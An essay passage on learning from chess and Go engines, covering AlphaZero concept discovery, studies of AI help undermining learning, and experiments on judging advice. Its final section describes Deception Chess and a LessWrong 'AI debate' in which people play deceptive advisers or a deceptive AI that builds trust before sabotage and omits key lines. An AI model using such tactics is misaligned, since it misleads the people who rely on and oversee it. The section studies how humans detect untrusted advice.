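A static concept, such as an open file, is visible in a single position. To find its direction, v, researchers take positions known to contain the concept and require v to give them high scores. Many lists of weights meet this requirement, so researchers choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights with minus signs ignored. This pushes most weights to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations.

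Nobody can collect labelled examples of an idea that humans don't have. For new ideas Schut's team therefore used dynamic concepts, which show in a sequence of positions, and let AlphaZero's search supply the examples. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero chooses and other lines that it rejects. At each step t, the chosen line has activations zₜ⁺ and the rejected line has zₜ⁻. The concept is the solution of

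minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t up to T

where T is the length of the line. In words, the positions on the chosen line must score at least as high as those on the rejected line all the way along. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and that subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gives (1, 0, 2) in one comparison and (−1, 1, 2) in another. A list of zeros would satisfy the formula as written, so we require the chosen line to score at least 1 higher. The weights (1, 2, 0) do this in both comparisons, and so do (0, 0, 0.5). The method picks the second list because its L1 norm is smaller, 0.5 rather than 3. The third activation therefore separates good plans from bad ones here, but we haven't learned what it stands for in chess.

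A single pair of lines would fit many possible directions, so the team added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen one a few moves later, each of which adds constraints. They ignored pairs that AlphaZero rated about equally, since its choice between them may be arbitrary.

The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, so that the ideas would be ones it had learned late in training. To choose layers, they counted the independent directions spanned by positions from AlphaZero's games and by positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the grandmasters' games 7,857. In the layer that selects moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. AlphaZero's games thus span 3 to 5% more directions in these two layers, which leaves some room for ideas that human games don't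 contain.

### Filtering for teachable and new ideas

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching because they apply to only one position or represent an idea humans already know. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by teachability. For each concept, they searched for other positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same constraints, and called these positions prototypes. They needed a student that could play chess but didn't know the concept, so they used the latest version of AlphaZero from training that agreed with the final version's first choice in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

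Any student might improve by copying a stronger player, so the team trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training to reach. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the prototypes being more instructive in general, rather than from the particular idea they share.

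The second filter is novelty. The team extracted a set of basic directions from the activations of human games and another from those of AlphaZero's games. They rebuilt each concept as well as they could from the first k directions of each set and compared the errors:

novelty of v = error using k human directions − error using k AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

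This novelty score compares games, which show what grandmasters play but not everything they know. Grandmasters may know a concept but avoid it because the calculation is too risky at the board. The concept would then be rare in human games and pass the filter.

### The queen's move to c1

Schut's team illustrate a concept with a position in which Black's king is on f8 with weakened defences. White's queen and rooks are aimed at that side of the board. Most players would take on h5 with a rook and try to break through.

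AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the queenside. This plan takes pressure off Black's king and needs many moves, which gives Black time to prepare, but AlphaZero's analysis finds no other plan that keeps White's advantage.

The team describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any such label oversimplifies. The label is almost useless as advice, because in most positions where the queen and rooks are pointing at a weakened king, a player should attack rather than move them across the board. Grandmasters already know that pieces can change sides, so they have to learn from the examples how to recognise the positions that call for it.

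In a second puzzle, the grandmaster who got it developed a bishop to e3, a natural square, on the ninth move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5. Black's h-pawn moves to h6 to attack it, and the bishop then goes to e3 anyway. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, but the same sacrifice loses if the black pawn is still on h7.

Someone who understands the idea would therefore know to check where the h-pawn is before giving up the queen. The chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* doubts that this concept is new. It argues that strong players know about provoking a weakness, and may miss the bishop move because they overlook one critical move deep in the variations. On this view, the grandmasters already have the idea and AlphaZero calculates better. Schut and colleagues accept that provoking weaknesses is familiar, but say the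 novelty is in how AlphaZero combines it with a long-term queen sacrifice. The disagreement affects what the grandmasters could have learned, because a few examples may teach an idea but will hardly improve a world champion's calculation.

### What the four players did

All four had won world championship titles. The blogger names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the study doesn't reveal who got which score.

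In the first phase, each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, giving a move and explaining their thinking. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and its main continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players what the concepts were or which one a puzzle belonged to. Each player got different concepts because the researchers wanted to try as many as possible.

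| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four grandmasters improved after the lesson, and as a group they went from solving a quarter of the puzzles to solving almost half. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. On the concept behind the bishop move to g5, one player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

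The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the 13 results come from only four people, so they aren't independent.

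The players called the ideas "clever" and "very interesting", and some moves "something new" or "not natural". One found the positions "very complicated" and said it wasn't easy to understand what to do. After seeing AlphaZero's solution, a player said the idea was very nice but "hard to spot".

The most detailed comment concerns a puzzle in which AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2. The grandmaster explained that the queen stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects f4, and will be better placed if White later advances the b-pawn. That advance is surprising because it exposes White's own king. The player gave the kind of explanation Hills requires for understanding, in their own words. But they had AlphaZero's line available, and it is easier to explain a move one has been shown than to find the next one.

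### How much the grandmasters understood

The third phase rules out the simplest kind of copying, because the players had not seen its positions before and could not find the moves by remembering AlphaZero's answers to the old ones. Scores on engine-graded professional games don't rule out such copying.

The researchers asked the players to explain their thinking, but counted a puzzle as solved only if the answer matched AlphaZero's solution, so a player with a different sound idea would fail. The players didn't have to play on against an opponent who deviated or say what would make AlphaZero's plan fail. The study therefore covers mainly one of the four tests of understanding, the altered position.

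The study's weakest point is that it had no control group of grandmasters. The student network was compared with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmasters studied AlphaZero's answers to random positions. Such a group might have improved just as much on the concept puzzles, which would mean the concepts made no difference.

Such a result is quite possible, because the players could have learned something about the test. After 12 puzzles in which AlphaZero rejects the obvious move, a sensible player will distrust the obvious move in the thirteenth. Schut and colleagues mention this kind of priming, but think it should affect top players less because they routinely look for unusual ideas. The first grandmaster's score of zero suggests that at least one of them did not look for such ideas enough at the start.

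Distrusting natural moves would raise a player's score on this test but make them play worse in real games, where the natural move is usually right. The researchers could have detected this distrust by including positions that look like the prototypes but where the natural move, such as taking the pawn on h5, is correct. Players who had understood when to move the queen to c1 would take the pawn in those positions, unlike players who had only learned to be suspicious.

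Chance also plays a part with so few puzzles. The players who began lowest generally gained the most, which would also happen if some of them had been unlucky in the first phase. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the first grandmaster, however. The four players solved 36% of all their puzzles, and someone with a 36% chance of solving each puzzle would miss 12 in a row only about once in 200 attempts.

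If the gains are real, they could come from trained judgement as easily as from conceptual understanding. The players learned from examples without names or rules, and even the researchers find it hard to say what the two puzzles with the bishop and the queen have in common. Their graph of how the concept the puzzles share relates to known ones links it to gaining space and to recapturing. These links narrow down what the concept is about, but a player couldn't use them to choose a move.

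The lesson was closer to studying AlphaGo's published games than to using Leela Zero, because players saw some variations but couldn't enter their own move and watch AlphaZero refute it. Schut's team suggest adding this feature in future work, along with more time. In the 2023 preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they call the result "an important first milestone", but in the published paper they write that it should be seen only as a proof of concept, because so few players took part.

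### Putting the engine's ideas into words

A label such as "maneuvers that span the chess board" fails because players can't tell from it when to use the idea. Several groups have since tried to get better descriptions from engines, mostly with language models.

The obvious way to explain an engine's moves is to use concepts players already know. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) took concepts that an old version of Stockfish uses to evaluate positions and found the direction representing each one in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. When the engine makes a move, their system identifies the concepts that matter most and passes them to a language model, which writes the commentary. By design, the system can express only concepts that humans have already named.

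That may leave out a good deal of what makes the engine strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 50 and 65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of move and contribute more to the network's strength. Those layers may still contain the concepts in a form that the detector misses.

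Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test whether an explanation in words holds up. They ask a language model why one move is better than another and have it write the reason as a small program that answers yes or no for any position. The program should answer yes in positions that follow the better move and no in positions that follow the worse one. It should also answer no in the harder cases, called nearby negatives, where the player makes the better move but then loses the advantage with a weaker one, so the board looks almost the same as in the yes positions. An explanation's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

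Leading language models do very badly on this test when simply asked for an explanation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. In one example, the reason given for White's advantage was that Black had a pawn on d6, which was true but mostly irrelevant. A player who sacrifices a bishop on h7 because the board "looks right" makes the same mistake.

Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first has the model propose general ideas and keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. It then picks the ideas that best fit the move in question. This raised Fable 5's average to 29.6%, and the method improved the scores of all eight models in Go as well. The explanations are still weak, since answering yes or no by tossing a coin would average about 35%. Each of the three scores would be around 50%, and the measure takes the lowest. Scoring well is harder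 for a fixed rule than for coin tosses, because a rule usually gives the same answer for two positions that look almost alike. A player needs the explanation precisely to tell such positions apart.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation without knowing which was which. They preferred BinProp's 59.9% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. On questions where all the players agreed, the figure was 74.6%, with an even wider interval. We also can't tell from these preferences whether reading the explanations would improve anyone's play.

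In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to Leela Chess Zero's network and trained it to recommend a move, predict the continuation and give reasons. In each round of training, the model explained the positions after its three most promising moves. A second language model merged the three explanations into one explanation of the original position, and the first model then learned to produce the merged version directly. After seven rounds, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730.

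Its use of chess concepts did not keep up with its playing strength. A judge scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether they used ideas such as forks and pins correctly and described the purpose of each move. The model, QUEEN, got 2.76, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model rated more than 600 points lower at chess, got 3.61. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge, so it graded its own explanations, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat QUEEN, with 3.30. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that invented motifs survive the merging step and pass to the next round. Training rejects explanations that lead to worse moves, but it does not reject a false reason attached to a good move.

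*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) comes closest to testing whether verbal descriptions of strategy help people play chess. The researchers gave 30 university students puzzles from a children's chess book. Students played some puzzles without help, some with the book's solution, and some with a description written by a language model from the engine's analysis. At each turn, the researchers tried the opponent's three best replies and continued with the one that the student answered worst. The score is the engine's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the student's winning chances at the end. Perfect play would have scored 0.722.

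| Students, by chess.com rating | No description | Book's description | Language model's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 | 0.396 | 0.494 | 0.453 |
| 801 to 1300 | 0.457 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| 1301 to 2000 | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.581 |
| All 30 | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |

Both kinds of description raised every group's average score, although individual students' scores varied by more than the gains. The strongest students gained least from the language model's descriptions. The groups are small because only 25 of the 30 students reported a rating.

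When the opponent always played the engine's first choice, the language model's descriptions raised the average by 0.152 and the book raised it by 0.121. When the opponent could deviate, the gain from the descriptions halved to 0.076, while the gain from the book fell only to 0.094. The descriptions seem to have covered the main line well but included too little about how to respond when the opponent leaves it, which is also a weakness of memorised preparation.

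Cui and colleagues also tried giving only the names of the relevant concepts, with language models as the players. A name such as "fork" doesn't tell the player where the fork is. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.622 with no help, 0.611 with the names, and 0.813 with a description of the engine's plan. A weaker model gained from the names, but much less than from the plan.

Descriptions that mention concrete moves work better, but they give away more of the answer. The students used each description on the puzzle it described, so they could do well by following instructions. Schut's grandmasters got no verbal explanations and had to solve new positions. Nobody in these studies got a verbal explanation and then had to apply it to a new position.

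## Study methods that build understanding and those that only feel as if they do

A player who studies alone with an engine gets a move and a numerical evaluation and has to work out the reasons for them. How much the player learns therefore depends on what they do before and after looking at the engine's answer.

| Way of studying | What the player has to do |
|---|---|
| Read the best move | Follow the engine's line and see that it makes sense |
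| Guess, then check | Choose a move without help |
| Explain the move, before or after seeing it | Give a reason for it |
| Play out one's own alternative | Find the reply that makes a plausible move fail |
| Review one's own finished games | Play a whole game unaided, then go back to the mistakes |

In all four tests of understanding, the player has to produce a move, a reply, a plan or a refutation. Someone who only reads the engine's best moves never practises this. They may not even be able to follow the moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the lines engines recommend are often too hard for most players, especially non-experts.

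### Watching, predicting and explaining

The cleanest comparison of these methods comes from *The effect of self-explanation and prediction on the development of principled understanding* (2007), in which de Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt taught a chess endgame to 45 psychology students who had never played. White has a king and a rook against a lone black king. White can always force checkmate, but has to drive the black king to the edge of the board first.

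After learning the rules, the students saw a grandmaster-strength program win this endgame from ten different positions. Fifteen students just watched, 15 predicted each of White's moves before seeing it, and 15 predicted the move and said aloud why the program would play it. When students in the third group guessed wrong, they also had to explain the difference between their move and the program's. Explaining takes time, so the researchers made the other two groups spend as long on each move as the third group did, which was about 42 seconds before seeing it and 12 seconds afterwards.

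The students had to work out how to win from the moves, without being told. The researchers and a chess master listed six principles for winning. For example, the rook should shut the black king into a smaller part of the board, and the two kings should face each other before the rook gives check. Sometimes White also needs a waiting move with the rook, so that Black has to give way.

In the last session, each student played White against the program from five new positions. The master, who didn't know which group each student was in, judged whether each move applied the principle the position called for.

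| Group | Checkmates in five games | Moves that applied the right principle |
|---|---|---|
| Watched | 1.33 | 49% |
| Predicted | 0.87 | 48% |
| Predicted and explained | 3.00 | 62% |

The explainers won 60% of their games, and the other students about 22%. This test is demanding by the standards of the chess and Go evidence because the positions were new, the program chose its own replies, and the students had to keep finding good moves until they gave mate. It covers altered positions, deviations and follow-ups, which is more than Schut and colleagues tested with their grandmasters. However, nobody asked the students what would make a move fail.

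Guessing moves without explaining them did not help, which is surprising because coaches often recommend it. The students who only guessed won slightly fewer games than those who only watched, though the difference could be chance. A student who guesses wrong finds out which move was better but not why. Guessing could still train a professional's judgement, because a professional gets thousands of corrections, whereas these students saw only ten endgames.

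The experiment doesn't show whether it is better to explain before or after seeing the program's move, since the explainers did both. Those who explained more beforehand won more games (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation for explanations given afterwards was 0.46, which in a group of 15 could be chance. The students who explained most may just have been the most able.

Explaining has its own risk, because a student can give a wrong reason and believe it. The students in the experiment often named only part of a principle. De Bruin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which explaining without feedback led to "illusions of understanding". *Self-Explaining*, a 2019 handbook chapter on the method, calls it powerful "when implemented appropriately".

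### Why looking at an answer feels like learning

Once a player has seen the answer, the position looks easier than it was. Masters took decades to find Edward Lasker's winning pawn move in Colle's bishop sacrifice, yet a club player who sees it can work out its purpose in a minute. Checking one move is much easier than picking it out of thirty or more legal ones, and the player already knows where to look. Because the reasons come easily, the player concludes that they could have found the move.

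Nothing then corrects this impression, because the engine gives the player the answer to the next position too. To find out whether they had learned anything, the player would have to meet a similar position later, without help.

Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, who argues that professionals mostly memorised their better openings, saw amateurs rely on engines too after starting to teach at an online Go school in 2020. The school's practice league had no ratings or prizes, so the teachers didn't expect cheating. Vazquez Nuñez now estimates that about half the students consulted an engine in at least one game and that one in ten did so habitually. Students who admitted it mostly said they were curious or lazy. They got stuck on an annoying move, and the engine was usually already running on a second screen. Others wanted to look competent and used the engine to avoid any move that lost more than a certain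 number of points.

All of them said that they were still thinking for themselves and could still improve. Vazquez Nuñez believes they were wrong, and says the same of people who only review their games with an engine afterwards. They remind Vazquez Nuñez of first-year mathematics students who can follow every step of a proof and have memorised the exercises, but are lost when an exam includes an unfamiliar question. Collins (2026), another teacher, quotes this account in *We will happily disempower ourselves* and adds that it brings to mind many of Collins's own students.

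The account is good evidence of what the students believed but weaker evidence that they learned nothing, because the school didn't measure their play before and after.

Some readers who discussed it online also objected that Go players have always copied stronger players' moves, at first from masters and later from online joseki collections, often without understanding them. This is a fair defence of copying openings before a game, but a student who looks up a move during the game loses the chance to find out whether they know it.

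Another reader thought that reviewing with an engine should work well if players first finish a game without help and then compare their moves with the engine's. A commenter replied that this teaches people to recognise good moves, which is easy because they know the engine is right, but has little effect on the moves they come up with themselves. The commenter compared it to mathematics, where checking a proof is far easier than constructing one.

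### Trials of learning with AI help

Several experiments have measured what people can do once the help is gone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), high-school students practised mathematics in three groups. One group used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot that would give answers, another used a version that gave hints without the solution, and the third practised alone.

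KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those working alone, but then scored 17% worse on a test without AI. Students with hints solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the test than those who had practised alone, so the hints prevented the harm without adding any measurable learning. If a student working alone got four practice problems out of ten right, a student with the chatbot would get about six and a student with hints about nine.

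Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either.

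The programmers used the assistant in very different ways, which Shen and Tamkin identified from screen recordings.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
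| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked for explanations or concepts did about as well as those without AI, and the two who asked questions after getting the code did best. An explanation after the answer can therefore work too, although two people are too few to show that it works better. The programmers also chose their own methods, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so the table can't show that asking made them learn.

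In Shen and Tamkin's study, some programmers pasted the AI assistant's code and others typed it out by hand, which took longer, but their quiz scores were about the same. A chess player who plays an engine's moves on a wooden board probably gains little from the extra effort either. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Fixing some of these errors requires understanding how Trio works, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned the most from solving them on their own.

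This is the closest any of these trials comes to testing the fourth method, in which players enter their own move and look for the reply that refutes it. An engine's refutation is like an error message, because it shows that the player's idea is wrong but not why. The programmers who passed their errors to the assistant encountered many errors and still had the lowest scores. A player who enters a losing move, reads the refutation and moves on may likewise learn little.

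These experiments were short (Shen and Tamkin's lasted about an hour), but newer research covers longer periods. Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests*, reports an experiment in which students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less several weeks later. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes students whose homework scores rose by 18% within six months of first using AI, while their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. Their entrance exam scores also fell by 18 to 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear. That study only observed the students, so something else that changed when they took up AI might explain the results.

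### A trial with chess players

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran a 12-week trial in which more than 200 chess club members trained at home against an engine adjusted to their level. According to the project page, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the program alerted all players at critical moments that an excellent move was available, without showing it. After the player moved, the program confirmed the choice or revealed the better move and explained it. Half the players could also press a button at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a continuation.

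Poulidis reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that players without a button for AI help improved by 64%, and players with one by only 30%. The players with the button did much better in training games at first, but the others eventually caught up. Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* adds that the difference in learning persisted in tests weeks after the training ended.

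The players without the button in effect guessed, checked their guess and then got an explanation. They also knew when to think hard, because they got alerts that players don't get in a real game. The players with the button got the same alerts and explanations but could skip the guessing. Poulidis found that asking for help did the most damage in positions that were difficult for the player but within reach, and made little difference in very easy or very hard ones.

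Some of the gap arose because players with the button practiced less. They completed 24% fewer training games, and many said the button made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer games would have reduced a gain of 64% to about 49%. The remaining 19 points of the gap would then come from learning less per game.

Even so, the players with the button learned something. Glessmer (2026) notes in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that both groups improved more than players who did not take part, although those who sign up for a training programme may already be keener than those who don't.

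### Whether learners notice

The Go students believed they were learning, but the players in the chess trial knew the button was bad for them. One said that using it "won't win me games against humans later on". The programmers with the assistant also rated their own learning lower than those without it, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had many gaps.

The difference may be that the programmers and chess players had to perform without help. The programmers rated their learning just after a quiz that had shown them what they didn't know, and the chess players took tests without the AI. The Go students could go months without such a check. This would explain why only some people are fooled, but none of these studies varied the testing to find out.

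Recognizing overreliance on tips isn't enough to fix it. The chess players who could press a button for tips did so about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth. When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% picked training with no tips, the most popular answer.

De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt found something similar in an earlier experiment, reprinted in the thesis *Fostering expert learning strategies in novices*. They taught 73 beginners to win with a king and queen against a king. Students who rated how well they had learned each move before choosing which moves to study again chose more sensibly, but they played no better in the test. Students whom the researchers required to restudy at least two moves per game did play better.

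### Reviewing one's own games

Reviewing a finished game has an advantage over looking up moves, because the player has already chosen every move without help. The chess site Lichess offers free reviews in which an engine marks the mistakes in a finished game and shows the best moves. *Who Benefits from AI* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) followed 52,000 Lichess players over more than five years and found that those who used these reviews improved more. But the reviews had no effect on average once the study accounted for motivated players asking for more of them.

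This conclusion depends on a statistical model of who asks for reviews, since reviews were not assigned at random. Riedl and Bogert also could not see how players used them. A player who only looked up the right move for their biggest mistake counts the same as one who spent twenty minutes working out why their own move failed, so an average effect of zero is compatible with some players learning a good deal.

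An earlier version of the research, *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, found that players were much more likely to review their wins than their losses, even though reviewing wins made their later results worse and reviewing losses made them better. Riedl and Bogert have since revised the paper to focus more on the differences between players, and now find that stronger players use reviews more often and benefit more from them.

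### What may not carry over to experts

Most of these learners were beginners in what they were studying. De Bruin's students had never played chess, and Bastani's were still at school. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were new to the library but not to programming. Anthropic, where the research was done, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The programmers who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

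Experts may need less prompting to explain moves to themselves. Shin Jinseo already looks for the reasons behind KataGo's moves, so telling him to do so would add nothing. De Bruin and colleagues cite a view that explaining to oneself helps most at an early intermediate stage and less for people who are already skilled. Their experiment contradicts this view's claim about beginners but provides no evidence about experts.

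The stronger club players in the chess trial overused the button as much as the weaker ones, although overuse did less harm to the more motivated players. McShane's remarks about Stockfish suggest that grandmasters are also tempted to consult the engine.

A bigger difference is that experts study engine moves whose reasons nobody knows. A student can win with a king and rook by applying six principles, and a chess master can tell at once whether the student has applied them. But when a Go professional explains one of KataGo's unusual middlegame moves, no teacher can tell whether the explanation is right, and a professional is better than a beginner at inventing a convincing explanation.

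A player can use the engine to check a reason for a move, even though the engine doesn't give one. If a move works because of a particular feature of the position, it should stop working when the player removes that feature. For example, someone who thinks the bishop sacrifice on h7 works against a black bishop on e7 only because White's h-pawn is on h4 can put the pawn back on h2 and see the engine's evaluation drop sharply. If the evaluation had stayed the same, the reason would have been wrong. This check takes longer than reading the best move, and none of these trials tested whether it makes strong players better.

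## Experiments in which people judge advice from stronger players and engines

People who study with an engine can usually assume its advice is good. In a few experiments, people had to judge advice without knowing whether it was good. Some of it was wrong, and some came from stronger players who wanted them to lose.

### The Deception Chess games

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, suggested a chess experiment. A weak player would get advice from three stronger players, two of whom were lying, to see whether the weak player did better with the advice than without it. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether people could get useful help with making AI safe from AIs they don't trust. Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, organised two such games.

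Zane describes the first game in *Deception Chess*. The advised player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the advisers about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, an engine that Chess.com weakens for human players. Zane guessed its real level at 1200 to 1300. At those ratings, Alex would score about 9% against it without advice. The four people discussed the game in an online chat for two and a half hours, and Alex made the final choice on each move.

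Alex won, but when asked who the honest adviser was, Alex gave a 70% probability that it was a player called aphyer, who was one of the liars. The honest adviser was Zane.

Alex had paid more attention to the moves than to the people. Alex played only moves that at least one adviser supported, treated agreement among all three as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky even when the advisers recommended them. Many of the suggestions were moves Alex recognised as good but would not have thought of. Alex concluded that evaluating a move is much easier than coming up with one.

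The game is weaker evidence for this than the result suggests. On move 21, Zane wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer also thought this was the best move, but made up a worry that the queen might get trapped there, hoping to turn Alex against Zane. Alex played a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped on d5, so Alex avoided a serious mistake by believing an argument that Aphyer thought was false. Nine moves later, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simple endgame that Zane believed was winning. Everybody found this suspicious, and Alex played something else.

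Aphyer had also planned to give honest advice until Alex trusted it and then sabotage the game, but Komodo played so badly that the game was over first. Aphyer thinks another 15 moves would quite likely have been enough.

The gap was wider in the other game, where Max was new to chess and the advisers had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. On move 22, Max's knight could capture a rook. Blake, the dishonest adviser, told Max to take it. Conor, the honest one, insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and Max took the rook. Max's queen was unprotected on g2, so White's queen captured it, and Max was checkmated 12 moves later.

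Afterwards Max was sure that Blake had lied and, on learning that there were two liars, correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Max still lost, while the other player won despite trusting a liar. Two games can't establish a pattern, but they do show that judging advisers and judging moves are different skills. Max could have rejected Blake's advice without knowing anything about Blake, just by seeing that White's queen was attacking g2. That takes looking one move ahead, which even a beginner can learn to do.

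For most decisions in the game, though, Conor could rarely discuss a line more than a move or two deep with someone still learning the notation. That left general strategic advice, which the liars could offer just as convincingly.

### Two arguments, one of them false

In another test on LessWrong, *AI debate* (2023), Richard Willis presented two chess positions and wrote arguments for each as two AIs, one truthful and one deceptive. Readers had to choose, without using an engine, which move they would play.

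In one position, the truthful AI recommended moving the queen to c5 and the deceptive one recommended exchanging queens. The three readers who answered all chose the exchange. One was rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation, and the others about 1900 and 1450 on Chess.com. The mistake was small, since Willis admits that the two moves were close in strength.

The 1450-rated reader explained the decision in the most detail. At first the truthful AI's move, queen to c5, looked right, and the reader found a strong bishop move to follow it. But the truthful AI didn't mention the bishop move and gave a long line that the reader couldn't follow. The reader took this as a sign of deception and voted against the truthful AI. Stockfish later confirmed that the bishop move was best, so the reader had found a better argument for the queen move than the truthful AI gave. The reader wrote that once a line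 goes more than about three moves deep, "I have to choose whichever AI is more persuasive".

In the other position, readers could question both AIs. The truthful one recommended advancing White's h-pawn one square, which keeps an advantage worth about two pawns. The deceptive one recommended advancing it two squares, which leaves White about two pawns worse. The same reader asked both AIs about several lines, tried a bluff, and ended up 75% sure of the deceptive one.

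The deceptive AI's main argument was a sequence of checks that would win a rook for a knight if Black captured a certain pawn. White does win the material, but the AI left out that Black gets the better position. The truthful AI had pointed this out about almost the same sequence when the reader asked about a different first move, but the reader didn't apply the answer to the line that mattered. The reader had therefore failed a version of the altered-position test. Willis thinks that questioning the truthful AI about the deceptive AI's argument would have exposed the disagreement, though the reader would still have had to decide whom to believe.

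Chris Land, a chess master who offered to take part in the LessWrong games, says that players often choose a weaker move because they never see the stronger one. A deceiver can therefore recommend a poor move and compare it with even worse ones. Alex's method of asking whether a move was better than the recommended alternatives doesn't work against this if no adviser mentions the good move.

### Advice from an unknown player

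Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, tested 102 tournament players in Lebanon. Each player looked at 20 positions and judged whether White or Black had a slight or a large advantage, so random guessing would give 25% correct answers. The players then saw an adviser's evaluations and could change their own, with a chance of winning $10 for a correct answer.

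One adviser had a rating of 2335, higher than any of the players in the experiment, and got 75% of the positions right. The other played for fun, had no rating and got only 15% right. Some of the players knew which adviser they were hearing from, and the rest knew only that it was equally likely to be either.

| Players | Correct before advice | After the strong adviser | After the weak adviser |
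|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rated half | 41.8% | 50.8% | 38.4% |
| Lower-rated half | 31.2% | 42.5% | 26.1% |

Copying the strong adviser would have given 75%, so both groups gained far less than they could have. Even players who knew the adviser was rated 2335 kept their own answer about half the time when it differed from the adviser's. Max made the opposite mistake by taking a liar's advice despite an explicit warning.

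Players who didn't know the adviser had to judge the advice by its content, and Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. This isn't surprising, because the advice was only a number. If a player has already evaluated a position as well as they can, a different number shows them that somebody disagrees but gives them nothing new to check. A bare engine evaluation also gives them nothing new to check, but they have much better reason to trust its source.

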